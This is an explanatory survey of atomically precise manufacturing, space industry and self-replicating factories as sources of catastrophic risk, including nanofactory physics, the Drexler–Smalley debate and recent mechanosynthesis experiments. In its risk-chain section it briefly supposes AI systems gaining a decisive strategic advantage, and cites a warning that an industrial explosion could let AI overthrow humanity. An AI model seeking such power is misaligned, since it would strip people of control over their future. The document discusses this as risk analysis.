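# Advanced nanotechnology, orbital infrastructure and self-replicating industry as sources of catastrophic risk

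## What is proposed and why it causes concern

Advanced nanotechnology, large infrastructure in space and self-replicating industry are three families of proposals for making things faster, more cheaply or in much larger quantities than industry can today. Some of the ideas go back to the 1940s. Most still exist only on paper, in computer models or as small demonstrations, and scientists disagree about whether the most ambitious could ever work. They raise concerns about catastrophic risk because machinery that can make almost anything could also be used to make weapons, and because a country, company or AI system that had it first might get so far ahead that nobody else could stop it. AI has made these concerns more pressing because it might solve the engineering problems that people have not.

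### The three families

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM), often called molecular manufacturing or molecular nanotechnology, means making products by controlling where individual atoms or small molecules bond. It would depend on mechanosynthesis, which is chemistry in which a positioned tool determines where a bond forms or breaks. Ordinary synthesis relies on reactants colliding at random in solution until enough of them meet at the right angle. Advocates envisage a nanofactory, a desktop-sized APM system that would turn simple chemicals into large products. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who did most to develop the idea, expects a nanofactory to follow a data file, as a 3D printer does, and to make everything modern industry makes and more. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a short review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, reports his view but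 takes no position on it.

The proposals for space vary widely in scale. An orbital data centre would consist of satellites that carry AI chips, run on sunlight and radiate their heat away, since there is no air or water in a vacuum to remove it. Factories on the Moon would dig up and refine lunar soil instead of relying on supplies from Earth. A Dyson swarm, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, would be a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun and capturing a substantial part of its output.

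Automated industry that reproduces itself could start on Earth with fairly familiar equipment: mines, foundries, chip plants and assembly lines, with robots and AI in place of people. A self-replicating system is a set of machines that together can make everything needed for another such set, so no single machine needs to copy itself. The research organisation Forethought stresses this point in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough note, which expects many factories to produce parts for machines that in turn produce parts for other machines. How such a system grows depends on its doubling time, which is the time it takes the stock of robots or factories to double, and on its closure, which is the share of its own parts and materials it can make without outside supply. An industrial explosion would be a rapid rise in physical production driven by automated factories building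 more automated factories.

These families of technology overlap, because a nanofactory or lunar factory that could build copies of itself would be a self-replicating system. Forethought treats nanotechnology as the last stage of an industrial explosion, after one stage in which AI directs human workers and another in which robots replace them.

### Ordinary nanotechnology

Almost nothing now sold as nanotechnology is atomically precise manufacturing (APM). The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a government research programme, defines the field by size, as the understanding and control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). This definition covers coatings, fine powders, carbon nanotubes and the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can push single atoms around on a surface. Open Philanthropy counts none of these as APM, because none allows programmable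 manufacturing of objects large enough to see and use. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* similarly distinguishes "evolutionary" nanotechnology, whose products were already reaching the market, from the "radical" kind that Drexler described.

Anyone who confuses ordinary nanotechnology with atomically precise manufacturing (APM) will misjudge both the progress and the danger. The 2015 US federal budget provided more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, yet Open Philanthropy found no focused research effort towards APM anywhere, so spending on nanotechnology is a poor guide to how close APM is. Open Philanthropy also knew of no argument that ordinary nanotechnology could cause a global catastrophe, and hazards such as toxic powders are a matter for existing regulators.

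### From von Neumann to 2026

The theory of self-replicating machines came before any plan to build them. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know what logical organisation a machine would need to reproduce. A common objection held that no machine could, because it would need a description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on for ever. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes von Neumann's solution. He imagined a machine with a memory tape in a "sea" of spare parts. The machine follows the instructions on the tape to assemble a second machine from the parts, then copies the tape into it. The tape does not need to contain a description of itself, because the machine can copy it without one.

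Von Neumann later demonstrated self-replication formally in a more abstract model, a grid of cells that can each be in one of 29 states. This showed that self-replication is logically possible, but not how to engineer it. His machine is supplied with parts that are already fairly complex. A real factory would have to make them from ore, which is the problem of closure.

In 1979, a working group at a NASA workshop compared two ways of making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon from a 100-ton starting payload. It estimated that ordinary machinery would need 6,000 years, while machinery that first multiplied itself would need less than 20. NASA's 1980 summer study then outlined a lunar factory able to build copies of itself. Robert Frosch, who ran NASA at the time, thought the necessary development might take a decade or so. His successors did not fund it, and nobody has built such a factory.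 This history comes from *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* by Freitas and Merkle (2004), who suspect that institutional resistance played a part. Freitas was on the study team, so this is an insider's account.

Drexler approached replication through chemistry. Living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosome, which assembles proteins. In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) proposed that engineers learn to design proteins, build machines out of them, and use those machines to build a second generation from tougher materials that could work outside water. He also expected molecular production to become fully automatic, including making more production equipment, so that labour costs could approach zero.

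His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", microscopic machines that would build things a few atoms at a time. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, one replicator copies itself in about a thousand seconds, its copies do the same, and after ten hours there are more than 68 billion. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) grew out of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes the field, says in *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* that by then his proposal had changed from swarms of assemblers to a desktop apparatus about the size of a microwave oven.

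Nanotechnology research did not develop in the direction Drexler proposed. Umbrello and Baum write in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018) that the prospect of atomically precise manufacturing was central to establishing nanotechnology as a research topic, but that researchers later played it down in favour of more modest aims. The statistician Cosma Shalizi found Drexler's book convincing around 1990 but had stopped believing it by 2004. In July 2026 he updated his notebook page *Nanotechnology* (1995) to say that molecular technology keeps improving but has "very much not developed along Drexlerian lines", which he does not blame on researchers being stupid or stubborn. Even Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026), an upbeat report on a preprint about placing carbon atoms precisely, calls Drexler's dream far from reality.

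Interest in the subject revived mostly because of AI. As AI systems improved, people began to ask what they might do for chemistry, robotics and factory design as well as software. In 2026, company plans for space, including SpaceX's orbital data centres, gave the old idea of industry beyond Earth some commercial backing.

### Thirty doublings

Drexler's bottle of replicators and NASA's solar cells both depend on repeated doubling. If 1 kg of machinery doubles every month, it grows to about a tonne after ten months, about 1,000 tonnes after twenty, and a little over a million tonnes (2³⁰ kg) after thirty. A machine of the same size that made 1 kg of goods a month, but no new machines, would have made 30 kg in that time.

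Half of the million tonnes would appear in the last month, so the growth would look unimpressive to an outsider for most of the period. A rival who started three months late would have an eighth as much machinery at any moment.

This growth is possible only if materials, energy and cooling keep up. In the thirtieth month the machines must take in at least 537,000 tonnes of material, have enough energy to turn it into finished equipment, and get rid of the heat. Growth depends just as much on closure, the share of its own mass that the system can make. If the system makes 95% and imports the rest, such as chips and precision bearings, outside suppliers must deliver about 27,000 tonnes of those parts that month. Otherwise growth slows to the rate at which the suppliers can expand.

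The time required also depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. With a doubling time of one year, which is roughly Forethought's tentative guess for the first fully automated robot factories, the same million tonnes takes thirty years. Hardly anyone disputes the arithmetic, and most of the disagreement is about whether the conditions would hold, and for how long.

### The argument as a chain

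The case for worry has four links, and it is possible to accept some and reject others:

1. AI speeds up design.
2. Design yields working machines.
3. The machines multiply.
4. Someone uses the resulting capability destructively, or a few people or AI systems hold it and everyone else does not.

Someone who gives each of the four links a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 24%. That is much lower than the chance of any single link, but still high for a catastrophe. If a link fails, that rules out only this route to catastrophe. AI could still do great harm with ordinary weapons and factories, and doubts about nanofactories are no particular reason to worry less about that.

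How far AI speeds up design depends partly on how capable it becomes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. An intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI doing AI research. The charity 80,000 Hours suggests in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* that automated research might bring APM much sooner.

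Whether AI would speed up nanotechnology depends on why progress has been slow. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that the field was stalling because people had not agreed on whether the technology was feasible or how to develop it. Richard Jones, a physicist and one of his critics, thought the main reason was that the science is hard. If Drexler is right, a large supply of AI researchers could solve the problem quickly. But if Jones is right, much of the work has to be done through laboratory experiments, where extra thinking helps less. Forethought accepts a version of this point, and expects some technologies to wait until industry can supply more equipment for experiments. Orbital data centres need little AI-led design because satellites, solar panels and chips already exist, so AI matters to them mainly as a source of demand.

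APM is weakest in getting from a design to a working machine. Nobody has built a nanofactory or anything close to one. According to Open Philanthropy, a US National Academy of Sciences committee that examined the idea in 2006 found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but thought nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such systems. That assessment is old, and it reflects a lack of knowledge more than a finding that APM is impossible. The open questions for orbital data centres are cost, heat and scale. Automated factories are somewhere between the two, since most of their individual processes run today with people tending them, but no one has run the whole set without people.

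Self-replication is what would make APM a danger to the world. A nanofactory that could not make another would produce goods at a fixed rate. Large-scale lunar industry also needs self-replication, as NASA's 6,000-year estimate shows, and a Dyson swarm could hardly be built without it. Orbital data centres do not need it. A constellation can grow as fast as factories on Earth build satellites and rockets launch them, which may be fast for the space industry but is not exponential growth from a small seed.

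The last link concerns people and politics as much as machines. Open Philanthropy judged that APM would probably make it much easier to develop new weapons and to produce them quickly and cheaply from a very small manufacturing base. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to allow complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Forethought warns that a fast industrial explosion could quickly give the leading nation a decisive economic and military advantage, and could let AI overthrow humanity sooner. An orbital data centre manufactures nothing, so it would affect the balance of power mostly through the AI it ran.

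APM would not automatically cause harm. Umbrello and Baum assessed its likely effects sector by sector. They expected gains for the environment, material wealth, space travel and even nuclear disarmament, but losses from violent rogue actors and more powerful AI. They leaned towards a net benefit but thought no definitive conclusion was possible. A runaway lead also requires that rivals fail to notice or respond. The specialists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed in 2014 and 2015 thought that, short of a secret government project, a sudden jump in dangerous APM capabilities was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely. They were judging a field that moved at the speed of human researchers, so their view is less reassuring if AI comes to do most of the research.

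## How atomically precise manufacturing would work

Arguments about whether a nanofactory could work usually concern the design in Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992). The book first calculates how far small parts shake, how often their bonds break and how much energy they waste when they move. It then covers bearings, gears, motors and computers, combines them into a factory, and ends with how one might be developed using existing tools. In Nanowerk's *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (2013), Drexler calls this approach "exploratory engineering". It relies on textbook science and deliberately leaves out poorly understood phenomena. A sound analysis of this kind can show that a machine would work if it were built, but not whether anyone will ever manage to build it.

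### From feedstock to finished product

The factory would take in small organic molecules such as natural gas, propane or acetylene, according to *What is a Nanofactory?*, a web page by the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose research network that Freitas and Merkle started. The factory would also need electricity, cooling and traces of other simple molecules to supply elements such as oxygen, nitrogen and silicon.

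Purification comes first, because a stray molecule on a tool would put the wrong atoms into the product. Drexler's sorting machines have pockets shaped to hold one kind of molecule. Each pocket picks up a molecule from the solution, carries it through a wall and releases it on the other side. Several sorters in a row remove most of what a single one lets through by mistake.

There is no solvent beyond the wall. Machinery binds each molecule to a carrier and keeps it in a known position and orientation. To make identical parts in bulk, Drexler proposed "molecular mills", which Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, describes as systems of tiny belts that run over rollers and carry the reagents. Where two belts meet, the rollers press a loaded tool against a half-built part, and the same reaction happens each time.

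That reaction is the mechanosynthesis step. The tool touches the workpiece, adds or removes one or more atoms, withdraws and picks up a new load. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reproduces one of Drexler's examples. A tool pushes a reactive carbon group into a strained double bond, twists by 90 degrees to break one bond, then pulls away to break the last one, leaving the carbon behind. A chemist working with a flask can heat, stir and add catalysts, but cannot grip and twist a single molecule.

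Mills are fast but inflexible. In the summary that Freitas and Merkle quote, mills make a variety of building blocks between 100 nanometres and one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across, and programmable arms put the blocks together. The system has ten stages, each with larger and slower machines than the last. Ten are enough because the number of original pieces in each product multiplies at every stage. If every machine joined a thousand pieces into one, a product of the tenth stage would contain 10³⁰ of the original pieces, more than the number of atoms in a car.

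Drexler's example factory makes a 1 kg object about 20 cm across in roughly an hour. The factory also weighs about 1 kg, so it could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all its own components, a demanding condition called full closure. The headline figures at the front of Drexler's book are slightly more cautious. As Open Philanthropy lists them, they include assembling 1 kg objects in under 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) and doubling the stock of production equipment in the same time. The factory would need a supply of feedstock, power and cooling, unlike the free-roaming replicators in the runaway scenarios.

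### Why small machines could run fast

If an engineer shrinks a robot arm to a tenth of its size in every dimension and keeps the stress in its material the same, the force it can exert falls by a factor of 100, because force is proportional to the cross-sectional area of its parts. Its mass falls by a factor of 1,000. The smaller arm can therefore move with ten times the acceleration over a tenth of the distance, so it reaches the same top speed and finishes each movement in a tenth of the time. Operating frequency thus rises roughly as 1/length.

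By this rule, if a metre-long arm places one part a second, a 100-nanometre arm could place ten million. Drexler assumes a slightly lower rate of more than a million operations per device per second. Output per kilogram of machinery rises in proportion to frequency, because smaller arms handle proportionally smaller parts. Drexler therefore claimed, in the exchange that Baum introduced, that shrinking moving parts a millionfold would multiply a factory's productivity per unit mass by a million.

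One such device would still produce almost nothing. Chris Phoenix, who also works on molecular manufacturing, points out in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) that a single fabricator placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build a gram of product. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and placing them all within an hour at that speed would take about 14 million billion devices. Freitas and Merkle say that thousands of manipulator arms could fit in a cubic micrometre. At a thousand per cubic micrometre, all the devices together would occupy 14 cubic centimetres. Making that many is the hard part, so the design depends on machines that build more machines.

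Under the scaling rule, mechanical power per unit of volume also rises as 1/length, which makes heat a bigger problem. If friction wastes a fixed share of that power, a box packed with tiny machines running at full speed would destroy itself. Drexler proposes running the machines more slowly and pumping coolant through branching channels. He calculated that a cooling system could remove about 100 kilowatts from a cubic centimetre at room temperature, roughly the output of 40 electric kettles. The scaling rule is only an approximation, because it treats matter as continuous and neglects forces between surfaces, which matter more as parts shrink.

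### Heat and precision

Every part of the factory would shake. For nanoscale parts at room temperature, thermal vibration matters far more than quantum uncertainty, according to the encyclopedia AccessScience. If an arm behaves like a spring, the temperature determines the average energy of the shaking and the stiffness determines how far the arm moves:

σ = √(k_BT / k_s)

Here σ is the typical distance by which the tip strays from its intended position, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and k_s is the stiffness. At 300 K, k_BT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is 0.020 nanometres, about a seventh of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms (about 0.15 nanometres).

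A stiffness of ten newtons per metre is low for an everyday spring (a 1 kg weight would stretch it by about a metre), but it is hard to achieve in something 100 nanometres long, so Drexler made his arms short and thick. Freitas puts the stiffness of contacts without a chemical bond at about 0.1 newtons per metre, which gives a spread of 0.2 nanometres, wider than the bond itself. He also reports that this classical formula is within about 10% of the full quantum calculation for spreads above roughly 0.01 nanometres, so it is accurate enough here.

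Rare errors large enough to bring the tool to the wrong site matter more than typical ones. Drexler (2015), in a talk to a US Department of Energy workshop, used an upper limit for the chance that a part strays further than a distance Δx in one direction: ½ exp(−Δx²/2σ²). For the arm above, the limit is less than one in a trillion at a distance of one bond length. But if the wrong reaction can start when the tip is only half a bond length off, the limit rises to about one in 1,800. The arm would have to be four times as stiff to restore the original figure.

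Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler expected mature systems to have an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per operation. A diamond cube one micrometre across has about 1.8 × 10¹¹ atoms, so at one operation per atom, about one block in 6,000 would contain a mistake, and the factory could discard it. If the factory kept every block, a 1 kg product would contain some 50 billion misplaced atoms. One of Drexler's popular descriptions assumes a much worse rate, one in a trillion, but still describes large products as having "just a few atoms out of place". At that rate, a 1 kg product would have about 50 trillion. In practice, the product must tolerate its flaws, and Drexler relies on spare components for that.

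The calculation shows that heat alone does not prevent a stiff machine from aiming at a single atomic site, but it assumes that stiffness. The arm, its joints, the tool and the workpiece all flex, and the softest of them matters most. Even two equally stiff parts in series, at 10 newtons per metre each, have a combined stiffness of only 5 newtons per metre. The formula leaves out chemistry, and a correctly positioned tool can still set off the wrong reaction. Heat and radiation also break bonds over time. The spring model does not include this, and Drexler covers it in a separate chapter on errors and damage.

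### Stiff machines by way of soft ones

The molecular machines in cells work very differently from Drexler's. A protein is a long chain that folds up in water, and mostly weak forces hold it in shape. Water molecules constantly collide with it, and the cell uses this motion to bring molecules together until the right ones fit. Drexler's machines would have to resist the same motion. They would be made of diamondoid, meaning diamond and other stiff solids with a dense three-dimensional network of strong bonds, such as silicon carbide or sapphire.

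According to the Foresight Institute, the appeal of a nanofactory is that it would combine the complexity of biological structures with materials as strong as diamond. Engineers already use strong materials, but shape them far more coarsely than atom by atom. Biology produces complex structures, but from weak, perishable materials that are stable only within limited ranges of temperature and other conditions.

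Only a machine that can already build diamond atom by atom could make a diamond arm of this kind. The protein machines that Drexler (1981) proposed offer a way around this problem, because proteins fold and assemble themselves. Open Philanthropy reports Drexler's later concept for a crude first positioning machine, a 3D printer that works in solution and uses motors to move its head in steps of about a nanometre. The head removes protective chemical groups from chosen sites on a surface. Building blocks then reach those sites by random motion and bind there, so the machine only has to select the sites.

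Such a printer can be soft because its targets are far apart. In a 2015 talk, Drexler assumed sites 1 nanometre apart and a stiffness of 0.25 newtons per metre, a fortieth of the value in the earlier calculation. The spread in the printer's position is then about an eighth of a nanometre, and the chance of it straying as far as the next site is below 10⁻¹⁴. But the printer is too floppy to aim at a single bond, so it can place only whole blocks.

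Later generations would make smaller, stiffer blocks, then seal off an interior free of water and air, and finally build with diamond. *Nanosystems* plans these steps backwards from the finished factory. One of the last steps is a "minimal" diamond-building system with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms. Freitas and Merkle say this system could tolerate an error rate as high as 10⁻⁸. At that rate, about four out of five copies would be flawless if each atom took one operation.

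Two advocates, Freitas and Merkle, would rather skip the protein route and build diamond directly with scanning probes, the fine needles with which some microscopes detect and move single atoms. Drexler thinks AI has removed the obstacle at the start of the protein route by making proteins much easier to design. But in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he writes that "the chain of required developments remains long", with several more generations of materials and devices to come.

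### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known attack on the idea came from Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, the hollow carbon molecules. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that molecular assemblers were physically impossible. He said a machine would need to hold several atoms at once to control a reaction, and its fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger that carried it and not come off.

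Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that December with three further letters. He denied that his machines would have such fingers. He said they would position reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. He added that enzymes and ribosomes work without fingers, so an assembler could too.

Smalley agreed that tools resembling enzymes could do precise chemistry, but he objected that enzymes need water. A machine that works in water cannot make anything unstable in water, he argued, and biology has never produced a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or aluminium. Without water, the tools would have to rely on a vast area of chemistry that he said had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioners would bring the reactants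 together, and chemical groups built around the reaction site could reproduce the helpful effects of a solvent or catalyst. He pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without biology, and said that mechanical positioning would add control over where each reaction happens.

Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. When two molecules react, many atoms have to move together along a particular path, and a robot arm controls only a few of those movements. He wrote that molecules pushed together will react, but usually in the wrong way. Drexler had said that if a reaction went wrong, engineers could change the conditions or pick another target. Smalley thought the reactions that would work reliably were bound to make up "a very, very short list".

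Drexler was right about the fingers, since his designs had none, and Smalley largely dropped the point. Smalley's doubt about the length of the list of workable reactions was a fairer challenge, and only experiments can settle it. In 2007 the Nanofactory Collaboration finished a three-year computer study of 65 reaction sequences using nine kinds of tool tip. Together, these sequences would be enough to build diamond, graphene and the tools themselves, and the researchers also calculated the side reactions they thought plausible. The study is a serious answer and gives a longer theoretical list than Smalley expected, but it comes from people who want the technology to succeed. In 2026 experimenters were still working on placing individual carbon atoms, and the list of reactions achieved in the laboratory remained very short.

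The two men also argued about politics. Smalley feared that talk of danger would turn the public against nanotechnology, while Drexler thought that false reassurance would backfire and that the United States could not safely ignore so powerful a technology. None of the specialists Open Philanthropy consulted suggested that the letters had settled whether APM was feasible.

### Surfaces, friction and noise

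In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, Richard Jones objects that Drexler's mechanisms are scaled-down versions of ordinary mechanical engineering, whereas strong surface forces and random thermal motion dominate at the nanoscale. He believes advocates seriously underestimate the resulting problems, especially for devices meant to work in ordinary conditions rather than in a very cold, near-perfect vacuum.

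Surfaces matter more in smaller objects because a larger share of the material lies near them. In a cube 5 nanometres across, more than a fifth of the material lies within 0.2 nanometres of the surface. In a one-centimetre cube, the share is about one part in eight million. Atoms at a surface have fewer neighbours than those inside, and they often shift into a new arrangement or bond to whatever touches them. A gear with a few hundred atoms along its edge might therefore not keep its designed shape, and two clean surfaces might weld together.

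Drexler considered these problems in *Nanosystems*, which has sections on the stability of surfaces, static friction and several ways in which sliding parts lose energy as heat. Designers can cap loose surface bonds with hydrogen, and they can shape a bearing so that the atomic bumps on its two faces never line up, which lets them slide with little resistance. He would limit random motion by making the parts stiff, and keep out water and air by sealing the working space. These solutions are reasonable, but they rest on calculations about parts that nobody has made. The solutions also apply to the finished factory, which starts out clean, sealed and rigid, while the early machines would have to work before any of that was in place.

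Jones's other objection concerns this gap. Like Drexler, he favours soft, biological approaches, but he does not see how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones. Open Philanthropy reports that he considers the transition "completely unclear" but also impossible to rule out on specific technical grounds. This may be the more important objection for a forecaster, because it would hold even if every calculation in *Nanosystems* were correct.

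Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, is sceptical for somewhat different reasons. He was more enthusiastic than Jones about the hard route, with scanning probes, but thought it would work only for a limited range of materials. He rejected the idea that large objects could be built atom by atom from any material one chose. He may not disagree much with Drexler on this, since Drexler also relies on a limited range of materials. Moriarty was also willing to do the experiments, and a British research council funded his work on diamond mechanosynthesis from 2008 to 2013, in collaboration with Freitas and Merkle's network.

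Both sides appeal to the ribosome. It reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order they specify, so physics allows programmable machines that build atomically precise products. The bacterial version consists of about 55 proteins and several RNA molecules. Thermal motion does not stop these parts from assembling themselves in a test tube, or the finished ribosome from working.

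But the ribosome does a much easier job than a nanofactory would. It makes only one kind of product, a chain that then folds by itself. Its amino acids drift to it through water, and it depends on a living cell for them, for energy and for spare parts. No organism makes diamond gears or runs a dry assembly line at a million operations a second. The ribosome is therefore good evidence for Drexler's early, soft machines, but only weak evidence for the hard ones that most of the extraordinary performance figures describe.

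### The 2006 review

Drexler's letters to Smalley had called for an independent scientific review. Congress asked a related question, whether molecular self-assembly could make materials and devices, and the National Research Council answered it in *A Matter of Size* (2006). The council's committee decided to also consider whether manufacturing systems could build complex, many-part products with molecular precision.

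Industry already uses self-assembly to make materials, membranes and simple sensors, but the process has no means of correcting mistakes, and the risk of error grows with the number of parts. If one join in a million fails, about 37% of products with a million joins will be perfect, but only about one in 20,000 products with ten million joins will be. Complex products therefore need some way to guide, sort or check their parts, as cells and factories do. This supports Drexler's view that molecular manufacturing needs more than chemistry in a beaker, but it does not show that his particular system would work.

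The committee was much less sure about Drexler's kind of factory. It wrote that such machines would have to combine very low error rates, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency to make large objects. It would not predict their performance because it had found no experiments on which to base a prediction. It also found the proposal hard to judge, because Drexler's work neither looks for new knowledge, as conventional science does, nor designs things that people can build fairly soon, as conventional engineering does. It recommended funding experiments to test the abstract models.

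Drexler calls the committee's recommendations favourable, and the Nanofactory Collaboration quotes them in its appeal for funds. The committee supported research but did not endorse the nanofactory. Britain's Royal Society was far more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. However, Open Philanthropy found that the Society's report discussed the subject on only two pages and cited little more than the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper and the opinion of one chemist. The American review is the better guide, and it leaves it to experiments to show whether such machines are possible.

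## What laboratories can build atom by atom today

Researchers at IBM arranged single xenon atoms on a nickel surface in 1990, but xenon barely sticks to anything. A durable product needs covalent bonds, in which neighbouring atoms share electrons. The most practical method so far starts with silicon covered in hydrogen. A microscope tip knocks off chosen hydrogen atoms, and a gas then reacts only at the bare spots. Physicists have used this method to build transistors and parts for quantum computers around single atoms. However, the gas molecules arrive at random angles, and researchers have precisely placed only a few elements this way, such as phosphorus and arsenic.

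In 2025 and 2026, CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, published experiments that come closer to mechanosynthesis as Drexler described it. Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors.

### An upside-down microscope

An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) moves a sharp metal needle over a surface, at a height of about a nanometre or less. A small voltage makes electrons tunnel through the gap, and the current changes steeply with distance, so the instrument can map individual atoms. The needle can also push or pull atoms, but researchers rarely know exactly which atoms are at its point, so a chemist who uses it in a reaction is usually working with an unknown ingredient. The point can also change whenever it touches something.

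Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this by swapping the positions of the needle and the workpiece. Their moving probe is a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall, which they heat until it has a clean, flat top tens of nanometres across. This flat top is the workpiece, or "build site". The probe faces a silicon wafer dotted with tall, narrow molecules. When it passes over one of these molecules, the molecule acts as the needle and produces an image of the build site. The operators can move to another molecule to get a second view of the same site and a fresh tool to use on it.

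The core of each molecule is adamantane, a cage of ten carbon atoms arranged as in diamond. In the main version, a germanium atom replaces one carbon at a corner of the cage. Three short legs bond the cage to the wafer. A pair of carbon atoms points up from the germanium, and an iodine atom on the end keeps the pair from reacting too early. CBN has made other versions. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a blog post by a CBN scientist, describes a molecule that offers a single carbon atom with two hydrogens attached.

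Each transfer takes four steps, in most experiments at about 4 K (four degrees above absolute zero) and always in a very high vacuum:

1. The operators locate a tool whose image is sharp, a sign that it is standing upright, and choose a site on the probe.
2. They activate the tool by raising the voltage until the iodine comes off. This leaves a highly reactive carbon atom at the tip.
3. They line the tool up with the site, set the voltage to zero and make the probe approach. If nothing happens, they try again 0.05 nanometres closer, taking a new image after each attempt.
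4. Once the two sides have bonded, they retract the probe until one of the bonds between them breaks. The carbon pair may stay on the probe, or the tool may pull an atom off it.

They then inspect the site with a fresh tool.

Barrera and colleagues calculated that moving a hydrogen atom from the probe to the tool releases about 2 electronvolts (eV) of energy, but that at a distance the atom first has to get over a barrier of about 1.2 eV. Bringing the two sides together shrinks the barrier and eventually removes it. Heat at 4 K supplies less than a thousandth of an eV, so it could not have gotten the atom over the barrier.

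### Results so far

The first experiments only removed hydrogen. In May 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues) reported adding a pair of carbon atoms to a hydrogen-covered probe. The researchers first used voltage pulses to strip two hydrogen atoms from the chosen site, and the carbon pair then bridged the gap. In June 2026, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues) described work on bare silicon.

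| Operation | Source | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | Barrera and colleagues | 27 of 28 |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | Cowie and colleagues | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Place a second pair beside it | Cowie and colleagues | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four carbons | Cowie and colleagues | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Extend the other pair as well | Cowie and colleagues | 27 of 32 (84%) |
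| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | Blue and colleagues | 107 of 197 (54%) |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool, at 4 K | Blue and colleagues | 63 of 63 |
| The same at 77 K | Blue and colleagues | 100 of 100 |

The largest carbon pattern in the May paper is an X made of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. The four-atom chains matter more for manufacturing, because making them required bonding new carbon to carbon already in place. If the success rates in the table hold for every attempt, the full four-step sequence, which ends with two chains side by side, should work about 70% of the time.

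The same tool produced the 54% rate (±7 percentage points) in June. Carbon can bond to bare silicon in many places, and the tool often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The May team had prepared the site so that only one result was likely, so preparing the surface can matter as much as designing the tool.

Blue and colleagues then redesigned the tool to remove silicon better. They shortened its legs and switched the germanium back to carbon, which strengthened the bond holding the carbon pair. The new tool removed silicon every time and never left carbon behind. It also worked at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which is much easier to maintain than 4 K. The team used it to remove about ten silicon atoms, one at a time, in an L-shaped pattern.

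These results bear on Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection, that a tool would be unable to let go of its atom. The germanium tool holds its carbon pair and usually releases it on a well-prepared site. But Cowie and colleagues had calculated nearly equal energies for the two competing bonds, 5.20 eV for germanium to carbon and 5.14 eV for silicon to carbon. If anything, that slightly favours breaking the silicon bond, which would leave the carbon on the tool. The experiment turned out better than this simple comparison suggested, but such small differences are a reason for caution about the many more reactions that have only been calculated.

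No one at CBN has reported building diamond. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes an earlier complaint by Philip Moriarty that nobody had done even the most basic step, removing a hydrogen atom from a diamond surface. CBN removed hydrogen from silicon, so its experiments do not strictly meet his test.

### Who has checked the results

All these papers are preprints by CBN staff, who declare a financial interest and have filed patents. The data behind the June paper are not public because the company treats them as its intellectual property, but academics can request some of them. CBN had submitted its two 2025 preprints for peer review, according to a conference abstract by Blue, Ahmed and colleagues, *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication based on inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy and molecular tools*. For the June paper, the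 team used Microsoft Copilot to simulate reviewers' comments.

The researchers identify their products by comparing microscope images with simulated ones, and the images alone cannot show exactly how the carbon atoms have bonded. *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (MacLean, Savoie and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful cross-check, as it reports the same carbon structures on silicon, made by stripping hydrogen from two common gases. This is not independent confirmation, however, because MacLean, Savoie and colleagues also work for CBN.

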